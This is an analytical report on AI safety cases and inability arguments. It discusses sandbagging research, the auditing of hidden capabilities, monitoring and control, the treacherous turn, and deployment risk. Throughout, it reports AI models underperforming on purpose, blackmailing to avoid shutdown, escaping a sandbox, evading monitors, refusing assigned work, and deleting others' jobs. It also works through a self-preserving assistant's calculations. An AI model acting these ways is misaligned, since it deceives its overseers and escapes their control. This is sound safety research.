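A model's goals can affect the test results used in an inability argument, even though goals are not part of the argument. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test or task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusing a request for safety reasons. Researchers can induce sandbagging to study it, or it could arise from goals a model learned in training. A model with foreign goals might well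 sandbag if failing a test would get it released with fewer restrictions. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* singles out tests for dangerous abilities as a particular concern, because their purpose is to find out what a model can do.

A model might sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a test. Balesni and colleagues propose that a developer can respond to this concern by arguing that the model isn't capable of sandbagging, that monitors would have noticed it planning to, or that the testers took measures that would have prevented it. Monitoring works best while models still do their planning in readable text. Arguing that the model is incapable of sandbagging can be circular, because sandbagging requires some of the same abilities as scheming. A model that fails a test of whether it can scheme may be unable to, or it may be able to and have failed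 on purpose.

There is little evidence of models sandbagging without being trained or told to. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* describes a mild case in which models gave less detailed advice about antidepressants to a user who mentioned planning to rob a bank. This looks more like a quiet refusal than an attempt to mislead testers, though it would also make a model seem less capable than it is. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only hiding it.

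### Can testers catch it?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four researchers from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless they received a hidden signal, which let the researchers check that the ability was still there. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

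In the first round the testers had 160 working hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only one they declared fit to deploy, called Cedar, was one of the two sandbaggers.

One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the testers had received as a trustworthy reference. The only difference was some extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The testers thought there was a 95% chance that it was sandbagging, partly because they expected a model of that apparent size to do better. (The rules of the contest probably encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence.)

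In the second round, the testers had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test, so the testers now recognised it as a sandbagger. They also became less suspicious of one harmless model. But they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagger, and ended with two of their five verdicts correct. They had run out of time to train Oak on the one test where it was underperforming. When the researchers did so after the contest, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

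Training was less useful for identifying which models had been sandbagging, because it also raised the scores of some harmless models. One gained 10 percentage points on a test of difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore treat detecting and removing sandbagging as separate problems, and find removal much easier.

To argue that a model is unable to cause harm, a developer mainly needs to remove any sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) through training. If the model still fails after effective training, it doesn't matter much whether it was sandbagging before. If an honest model improves with training, the developer should use the higher score, because the argument depends on the most that the model can do. The score after training can overstate the model's ability, however. In a noughts-and-crosses test where the opponent always made the same moves, a model could win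 by memorising a single game.

### Can testers undo it?

The single correct answer worked well, but the result comes from only two sandbagging models, both of which researchers had trained to respond to a signal. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to restore the performance of such models than that of a model that sandbags because of its own goals.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested models whose performance was harder to restore. They trained models to do badly at dangerous biology or AI research tasks, then tried to recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the original model passed about 65% of coding tests. The version trained to underperform passed about 20% when it saw signs of a safety test, and reinforcement learning barely improved that rate. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples restored its performance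 in about 100 training steps. On a set of biology questions, ten steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%.

These results support using supervised fine-tuning as the main test of inability. A developer who had tried only reinforcement learning could have concluded that the models lacked abilities they had. Automated monitors could also tell the sandbagging models from weaker ones, but this was easier because they reasoned openly about underperforming.

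Jang and colleagues also examined leading models that nobody had trained to underperform. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back during training if they knew enough about how the training worked. They did so more often when they discovered this information in their surroundings than when the researchers told them.

Correct examples are not always available, because the people or models supervising the training may be unable to produce a good answer to a very difficult task, or even recognise one. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, studied this problem with mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Fine-tuning on a much weaker supervisor's answers did not restore a model's full ability, and reinforcement learning alone usually taught it to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. Combining the two methods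 brought out the models' ability much more reliably.

The combination failed when the models could tell training from deployment, because they could perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. This is a serious limitation, since the growing situational awareness described earlier makes it harder to keep models from telling training and deployment apart.

The training methods may also look good because the test models are fragile. *Brittle model organisms obstruct deception elicitation work* (Basani, Tan and Li) warns that fine-tuning may accidentally erase an artificially trained behaviour, giving researchers the false impression that their method works. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that earlier test models revealed withheld information too easily to prove much, and built one that mostly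 kept withholding it under repeated questioning and unrelated training. Nobody can say with much confidence how a model that sandbagged for its own reasons would compare with these test models.

For now, a developer can make a fairly good case that a model isn't hiding an ability if the model still fails by a wide margin after being trained on correct examples of the task. The case is weaker for long or open-ended tasks, which matter most for gaining power, because good examples are hard to produce and a model working through a long task may soon face a situation unlike any in its training.

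### What safety engineers would change

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. In industries that use them, engineers are supposed to start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and ask whether it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not only because test flights ended without a crash.

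The criticism applies especially to inability arguments, because nearly all the evidence for them comes from testing a finished model. Developers who have only seen a model fail may not know why it failed, or whether a small change in training would have made it succeed. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data would give them some reason to expect the ability to be missing.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize the cyber template for attaching evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. The evidence consists of plans to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and shut the model down in an emergency. These plans might limit the damage from a new kind of attack, but they don't show that the model is unable to carry one out.

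Another objection is that an inability argument can count only catastrophes as harm. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. Safety engineers normally keep a hazard log, a running record of possible sources of harm and what anyone has done about them. This log could include failed break-in attempts, which an inability argument can leave out.

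Under one proposal, developers would identify hazards before building a model, eliminate the ones they can and reduce the rest. Someone must then take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. British safety regulation requires that risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a company should keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The safety case would draw on evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards.

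Feakins and colleagues use knowledge about weapons as an example. Developers can't remove all of it from a model's enormous training text, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add more safety training to catch what the first round missed. Finally, the developers document the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. This is a sensible way to reduce misuse, but it is no longer an inability argument, because the model has the knowledge and safety depends on it refusing to share it. If the model may have foreign goals, its trained refusals are weaker evidence of safety than a lack of knowledge would be.

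The comparison with engines also has limits. Engineers can often calculate how a design change will affect an engine, but AI developers can't reliably predict which abilities a training decision will produce. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not transfer to AI. AI safety cases will probably have to rely more on tests of the finished product than aviation safety cases do, even if developers also keep better records of how they built the model.

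Balesni and colleagues want their arguments to apply throughout a model's development and use, because a scheming model could sabotage research or escape its restrictions while its developer was training or testing it. An argument made just before release that the model is unable to cause harm would come too late to prevent this.

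## How growing capability weakens the protection

An inability argument applies only to the skills and tools a model has at the time. The unskilled grid system is harmless until it becomes more skilled, and AI developers work to make their systems more skilled.

### How an AI becomes more capable

The protection can weaken most obviously when a developer builds a new model. Each model needs its own tests, because abilities can rise suddenly from one to the next. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates that the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 was as large as several ordinary releases combined. A developer who had shown that Opus 4.6 was safely below some limit would therefore have learned little about Mythos Preview.

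A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights if someone gives it better tools or lets it use more computation on each task. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discusses software that would run Claude Opus 4 a thousand times on a task and choose the most common answer. METR thought an expensive setup of this kind might make the model reliable at many software tasks lasting an hour or more, though Anthropic had found that the model often made clear errors after some tens of minutes. Repetition helps most when a computer can check the answers and pick out one that works. METR didn't think this made Opus 4 dangerous, because the setup would be impractical and sabotage would require far more than the ability to do hour-long software tasks.

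Some systems learn during use. An agent that keeps notes, or reads a manual halfway through a task, may be able to do something on Friday that it couldn't do on Monday. This kind of capability growth is probably the hardest for a developer to track, because new models are normally tested before release, but an agent can pick up a skill from a document without anyone's approval.

In principle, a developer could stop while its systems were still too weak to be dangerous. Carlsmith argued in 2021 that commercial incentives discourage this, since more capable systems are more useful and a company that stops may lose customers to one that doesn't. The incentive has grown since then. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at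 an eightfold annual rate in 2026. That revenue pays for more computing power, which helps produce the next model.

Companies sometimes hold a model back. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one. But Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

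### Working out a safety margin

Developers can estimate how long an inability argument will last if they know how far a model is from being dangerous and how fast it is getting closer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) defined a common yardstick, a model's time horizon, as how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Suppose that danger begins at tasks that take a person 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, and that the best model manages 20-hour tasks. These figures are only illustrative. The time left is

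time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous horizon / present horizon).

Three doublings remain, because log₂(160/20) = 3. The margin lasts 12 months if each doubling takes four months, or six months if each takes two.

If danger begins at 80 hours rather than 160, or if better elicitation would have shown that the model can already manage 40 hours rather than 20, the developer loses only one of the three doublings. By contrast, an error in the doubling time changes how long all three take.

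The 50% success rate is also somewhat arbitrary. An AI that can fail unnoticed might be dangerous once it completes 160-hour tasks 5% of the time, which would happen well before its horizon reached 160 hours. An AI that gets only one chance might need to be much more reliable than 50%.

Safety work also takes time, which uses up some of the margin. The pilot report that METR reviewed came out in late October 2025 but was based largely on evidence from before 20 August (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's August 2026 report came out only a month after the date it described, 15 July, but METR's review of its misalignment section did not come out until 20 October. By then, a model with a six-month margin on 15 July would have lost more than half of it.

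### The pace of progress in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

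Part of the evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) says METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. Outsiders can't examine the rest of the case very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

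Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original measurements showed time horizons doubling every four months. The table applies METR's range to that figure. The results are rough because the acceleration comes from a different measure and may not apply to time horizons.

| Pace compared with before | Doubling time | Margin with three doublings left | Margin with two doublings left |
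|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 1.3 times as fast | 3.1 months | 9.2 months | 6.2 months |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 3 times as fast | 1.3 months | 4 months | 2.7 months |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capability is also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Once models can do nearly all of these tasks, the scores no longer show how much more the models can do. METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer, but it had to estimate how long because paying enough experts to spend weeks on each one would be very expensive.

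The update also included open-ended tasks, and models did much worse on those. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve.

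The abilities that current agents lack most, such as stealth and strategic judgement, are hard to check. This is mildly reassuring, because models may remain too weak in stealth to seek power even after they are capable enough at coding. But progress in stealth is also difficult to measure for the same reason, so developers know least about how close models are to gaining the ability that matters most.

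### What Anthropic has argued its models cannot do

Anthropic's risk reports show how a developer's inability claims can change as its models improve.

| Report | Main model | Ability that the model is supposed to lack, or that the report examines | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Doing highly complex tasks reliably, and hiding its reasoning or covering its tracks on them | Very low |
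| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Undermining the tests of its alignment | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Opaque reasoning, keeping secrets, and careful, decisive action | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Undermining oversight covertly | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) considered the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Its three main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work; that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks; and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

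The claim about complex tasks offered a lot of protection. A model that can't work alone for an hour can't run a month-long campaign of sabotage, even if nobody is watching. METR agreed with this claim and mostly agreed with the others. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, too simple to need writing down. Anthropic had also argued that pretending to be weak would not serve most of a misaligned model's purposes. METR replied that such a model might want to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. METR still agreed that the risk was very low.

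By February 2026, the argument relied less on poor reliability and more on the findings of the alignment assessment, in which researchers test a model for bad behaviour and hidden goals. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 gave poor reliability as one reason to believe that the model couldn't undermine that assessment. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected its conclusions to stop holding if capabilities jumped, if models began to reason in new ways or if they worked more widely without supervision.

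Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examined whether Mythos Preview could reason opaquely, keep secrets and act carefully and decisively. Anthropic still rated the risk as very low, but said it would have to make faster progress on reducing risks to keep them low. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. The success rate rose within two months, from 0–3% for Opus 4.6 to about 4–5% for Mythos Preview, according to *Covert Capabilities*, a summary of Anthropic's results. At a 5% success rate, people are safe only if somebody notices the 95% of attempts that fail.

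### The argument of August 2026

In its section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers eight ways a model with access to an organisation's systems could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself to outside machines.

The report divides most of the risk into three parts. Known misalignment is bad behaviour that Anthropic has reason to believe exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown context-dependent misalignment only in particular ones. For each part,

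risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It is less confident about severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts. If severe pervasive misalignment existed undetected, Anthropic thinks people would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its case against that danger therefore depends mostly on such misalignment being unlikely to exist.

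The report's Claim 1 is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Mowshowitz notes that, by the report's own account, many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. For example, Anthropic has seen no severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models or in its tests, but this is evidence only if the misalignment would have been visible. The report also lists as limitations that covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly with scale.

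The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it out, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising what they do and at choosing when to act. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring gives some independent support. A METR researcher playing a misaligned AI disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But according to METR's June progress report (2026), monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model that has to plan in writing produces similar notes, which monitors can read.

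This protection lasts only while models need to write their plans down and do so honestly. Mowshowitz points to an incident in the August report in which Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. If graders penalize a model for bad thoughts, it may learn to stop writing them down.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk mainly because of the UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company, which had not yet seen the transcripts of the incident, thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating was a sensible precaution, because an event that Anthropic didn't expect can be a reason to have less confidence in its arguments even if they are valid.

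Mowshowitz also prefers a rating of "low", even for a reader who accepts all of Anthropic's main claims. The report separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total risk could hardly be rated lower than that.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the misalignment argument for METR. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the stated evidence, but they had no separate data to check that evidence against. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and its comments did not change METR's conclusions.

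METR had much more data when it reviewed the report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagrees with Anthropic about how close they were to the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that they had already crossed it. Such a threshold is supposed to give a developer time to prepare, and some of that time is lost if the developer doesn't realise that a model has crossed it. According to the security commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

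### From "cannot do harm" to "cannot hide it"

In 2025, Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan, whether or not anyone was watching. By August 2026, it was arguing mainly that its models couldn't misbehave on a large scale without leaving signs. A capable model that leaves signs is harmless only if somebody checks for them and can act on them in time. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, Anthropic has moved much of the way from an "inability" argument to a "control" argument.

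An AI that fails to hide its actions can still go unnoticed if monitors check little of its activity. According to the security commentary, the cyber incidents behind the higher rating all occurred in a category of traffic of which Anthropic's monitors examined only 0.2%. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection about Anthropic's own hacking incidents, which the company found only by searching old records.

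Sandbagging could also make Claim 1 circular, since a model that was good at hiding might deliberately do badly on tests of that skill. How much this matters depends on how likely a skilled model would be to fail the test on purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities, and that a model without them would score badly 95% of the time.

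| Chance that a skilled model would score badly | Suspicion after a bad score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 10.5% |

If every skilled model would deliberately fail the test, a bad score is no evidence that a model lacks the skill. Otherwise it is evidence, though often weaker than it looks. Inferring a lack of skill from a bad score is fully circular only if the developer's sole reason for expecting an honest attempt is the belief that the model can't hide anything.

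There are other reasons to expect a warning before models can hide their covert skill. Fine-tuning on good examples can often restore an ability that a model is hiding, although good examples of long covert plans are hard to produce. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is holding back. Finally, some earlier model was almost certainly too weak to fake its results, so its low scores reflected its real ability. If each later model is only slightly more capable than the one before, developers should see scores for covert skill begin to rise before any model is good enough to conceal it.

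This last argument is probably the best defence of Claim 1, but it holds only if progress comes in small steps. A jump as large as the one to Mythos Preview could take a model past the stage at which its growing skill would have been visible. The argument also offers little reassurance about the simple, unwritten reasoning that worried METR in 2025, since a model might not need much skill to hide such reasoning.

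### Bostrom's treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a pattern called the treacherous turn. An AI with foreign goals cooperates while it is weak, because cooperation keeps it running and earns it more freedom. When it is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating, perhaps without warning. Its record until then would look like a safe AI's, which could mislead its operators. If each smarter system caused fewer accidents than the last, people would reasonably conclude that smarter systems were safer, and that could remain true until one was smart enough to take over.

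Other people expect weaker systems to fail visibly first. To wait for the right moment, an AI has to keep the same goals for months, know when people are watching, judge its chances of success accurately and hide its goals. An AI that acquires foreign goals before it has all these skills will probably act too soon and get caught.

Waiting is also risky for an AI that its developer may soon replace. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 88 to an AI that expected a 0.9 chance of success next year. Suppose the AI sees a 0.2 chance that it, or a successor with the same goals, will still be running by then, and assigns a value of 0 to being replaced by an AI with different goals. Waiting is then worth 17.6, and the chance of success it needs to act today drops from 0.9 to about 0.31. AI companies replace their models often, so an early attempt seems more likely than it would be if the AI expected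 to last. However, an AI that expects its successors to share its goals has no reason to hurry because of replacement.

### Which pattern the evidence supports

So far, AI systems have mostly misbehaved openly. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in their written reasoning and in system logs. In one case at OpenAI, monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that leading models in simulated workplaces covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. In earlier experiments, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Current models also tend to overestimate their chances of success,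 which should make premature attempts more common.

Sometimes people notice what an AI has done only because the damage is obvious. The August report describes an agent at Anthropic that deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, apparently by mistake. Monitoring didn't cover the agent, and staff found out because the jobs had disappeared, so a more careful agent might have gone unnoticed.

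These cases show that current agents are often careless, but they don't rule out patient ones. The agents in the real incidents were mostly trying to complete a task and had little reason to hide from people for months. An AI waiting for a better opportunity would not have appeared among the incidents.

There is no direct evidence that any model is waiting for a chance to seek power, but there is evidence that models are gaining one skill they would need to do so, which is recognising when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses tests in which researchers used readings of a model's internal activity to judge whether it had recognised a test and let that affect a substantive choice. They judged that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three recent Claude models.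 Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. It could make a model behave better than it would in real use, or worse if the model decides that nothing in the test matters.

The same uncertainty affects the follow-up to the Mythos 5 incidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagreed about whether newer models behaved better in repeated tests because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested.

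Visible failure is the better supported pattern for the models of 2026. This may change, because developers respond to each failure by training against it, and that training could remove either the foreign goal or only the behaviour that revealed it. Rein also warns that a capable agent could attack the tools that record and display its actions. Developers would then see fewer incidents whether their models had become safer or better at hiding, so a fall in incidents would be good news only if developers could also show that their records were intact.

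### What could take over from inability

When a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to do harm, it can argue instead from control, trustworthiness or deference to an AI adviser. Control is the closest replacement, because it doesn't require knowing the model's goals, and developers already rely on it for models that are capable but bad at avoiding detection. But control must keep improving as models do. Arguments from trustworthiness would last longer, since an AI that really shares its operators' aims doesn't become dangerous just by becoming more capable. But they require knowing the model's goals, which nobody can yet measure reliably. Deference has the same problem, because someone must first establish that the adviser is trustworthy.

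In a 2021 report, Carlsmith suggests that while AI systems are still too limited to be dangerous, developers could use them to help find safety methods that will work on stronger systems. If this succeeded, developers would need to rely on inability only until the new methods were ready.

The first difficulty is that the assistants may have foreign goals themselves. A system too weak to seize power may still do safety research badly on purpose, or leave a flaw in a method that a later system could exploit. Both kinds of sabotage need much less skill than an escape, and Anthropic includes both among its eight pathways.

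The assistants may also be weakest at the work that matters most. Developers would need them to judge which research directions are promising and to design tests that a stronger system couldn't fool. When METR gave models a very similar task, its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models are more helpful with parts of the work that a computer can check, such as writing code for an experiment.

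A further problem is that AI accelerates capability research as well as safety research. Suppose a developer has a 12-month margin and needs 12 months of safety research. If AI doubles the speed of both, the safety research takes six months but the margin also shrinks to six, so the developer gains nothing. If AI doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.3 times as fast, the safety research takes about nine months and the margin runs out about three months before it is finished. The proposal therefore works best if a developer devotes much more of its AI labour to safety than to capability, or slows down its capability research, but the incentives Carlsmith describes make this less likely.

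Finally, developers can test a new safety method only on the systems they have. A method that works on a model that can't hide its goals may fail on one that can, and developers couldn't find this out until they had built the stronger model. Building up to that model in small steps and retesting the method at each one would reduce the risk, but it wouldn't help if the stronger model could conceal the failure.

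## How wider deployment weakens the protection

A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. Its operators can give it new permissions, let it run for longer, start more copies or connect it to other agents, and any of these can give it an opportunity to gain power even if its weights stay the same. In Carlsmith's terms, these changes enlarge *D*, the set of inputs that the system receives in practice, so *D* is more likely to include an input on which the system would seek power.

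### One assistant, five jobs

Suppose a small software company uses an assistant whose foreign goal is to keep a copy of itself running after the company retires it. Anybody can download the model, and the assistant already has the ability to install it, so it lacks only a server and someone to pay for the server.

| Job | What the company gives it | What it could now do for its goal |
|---|---|---|
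| Answering questions about cloud computing | A chat window | Try to persuade someone to run a copy |
| Explaining the monthly bill | Permission to read the cloud account | Learn which servers nobody checks |
| Tidying up unused servers | Permission to start and stop servers if a person approves | Ask for a server under a plausible pretext |
| Managing the account overnight | The same permission without approval, and a file for notes | Start a server for its copy and keep track of it for weeks |
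| Managing all the company's accounts | Permission to create accounts, set budgets and give other agents access | Give its copy an account and a budget |

The company has a good reason for each change, and the assistant's skills stay the same throughout. The assistant needs a human accomplice in the first job but only a few commands by the fourth, where the cost may go unnoticed in a bill that the assistant itself explains to the staff. Someone who reviewed only the latest change would see a modest request, such as skipping approval at night.

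Broader permissions can raise the assistant's chance of success and lower the threshold described earlier, which that chance has to exceed. Suppose the assistant had to break into someone else's account to get a server, with a 0.1 chance of success and a trained aversion to hacking that put *c* at 30. With the other illustrative values unchanged, the threshold was 0.5, so it didn't try. Once it manages the company's own account, it no longer needs to hack. If *c* falls to 0 and its chance of success rises to 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.25 and the assistant goes ahead, even though its aversion to hacking hasn't changed.

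### Longer runs and linked agents

A longer run gives an agent more chances to come across something useful. If the assistant has a 0.1% chance each hour of finding a password that someone left in a file, it has about a 15% chance of finding one in a week of continuous work.

A system that works alone for longer also has more time to work around an obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. It once spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could publish a result that OpenAI had told it to post only on the company's Slack. These are different models, so some of the difference comes from training as well as from the extra time.

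Approving actions one at a time works less well on long runs, because each step can look acceptable even if nobody would approve of the outcome. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. In replays of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access. It accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so a company that lengthens its agents' runs will probably discover some problems only after doing so.

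Linked agents can pool their permissions. One agent at the software company might be able to read passwords but not start servers, while another can start servers but has no passwords. Assessing each agent separately would miss what they could do together.

Attitudes can also spread between agents. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news account of Anthropic's August report, describes agents that Anthropic had asked to look for training data that could cause misalignment and that human reviewers probably wouldn't flag. One agent wrote in a shared notebook that it felt uncomfortable about evading safety monitoring, and the others began refusing the task too. A supervisor found out after three days because the work was going slowly. The agents' reason for refusing sounds fairly respectable, but Anthropic called the episode concerning because such behaviour could cause worse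 problems if it became widespread.

Agents that share an environment don't necessarily cooperate. In another episode in the same account, Anthropic accidentally made several Mythos 5 agents share files, tools and a usage allowance while each worked on mathematics problems. The agents eliminated competing agents and tried to avoid being eliminated themselves. Carlsmith points out that copies of one model might each want power for themselves, like clones of a psychopathic egoist.

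### How much work agents now do

An agent inside an AI company may work close to the training data, the monitoring software and the weights of the next model. Such agents now do a lot of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that before June, agents in the company's research organisation ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

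The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) covers OpenAI's November follow-up report. In October, each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 workdays per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. That is two doublings in about two months, consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase may reflect more expensive models.

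OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. The agents' skills are uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. But an agent that watches training runs is close to the development of its successors even if it writes poor inference code.

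Outside AI companies, use is lower but growing quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

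These figures all measure the work agents do rather than the permissions they have, and nobody publishes comparable figures on how many agents can spend money, create accounts or change their own monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's tests show how much access a government body may give an agent. As described earlier, the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and Mythos 5 used it against real people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the model was intentionally running without its cyber safeguards. Together, the internet access and the missing safeguards left outsiders with much less protection than either would have alone.

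### A million runs a day

A rare event becomes common if there are enough runs. Let *n* be the number of runs, *m* the chance that a run meets a workable rogue option, and *t* the chance that the model takes the option if it meets one. Then

expected cases = *n* × *m* × *t*.

Suppose the model meets a rogue option in 1 of every 1,000 runs (*m*) and takes it in 1 of every 100 of those runs (*t*). It then takes a rogue option in one run in 100,000, so a million runs a day would produce ten expected cases. If the runs are independent, the chance of a day without any cases is about 1 in 22,000. Broader permissions could raise *m* to 1 in 100, resulting in 100 expected cases a day with no change in the model's inclinations.

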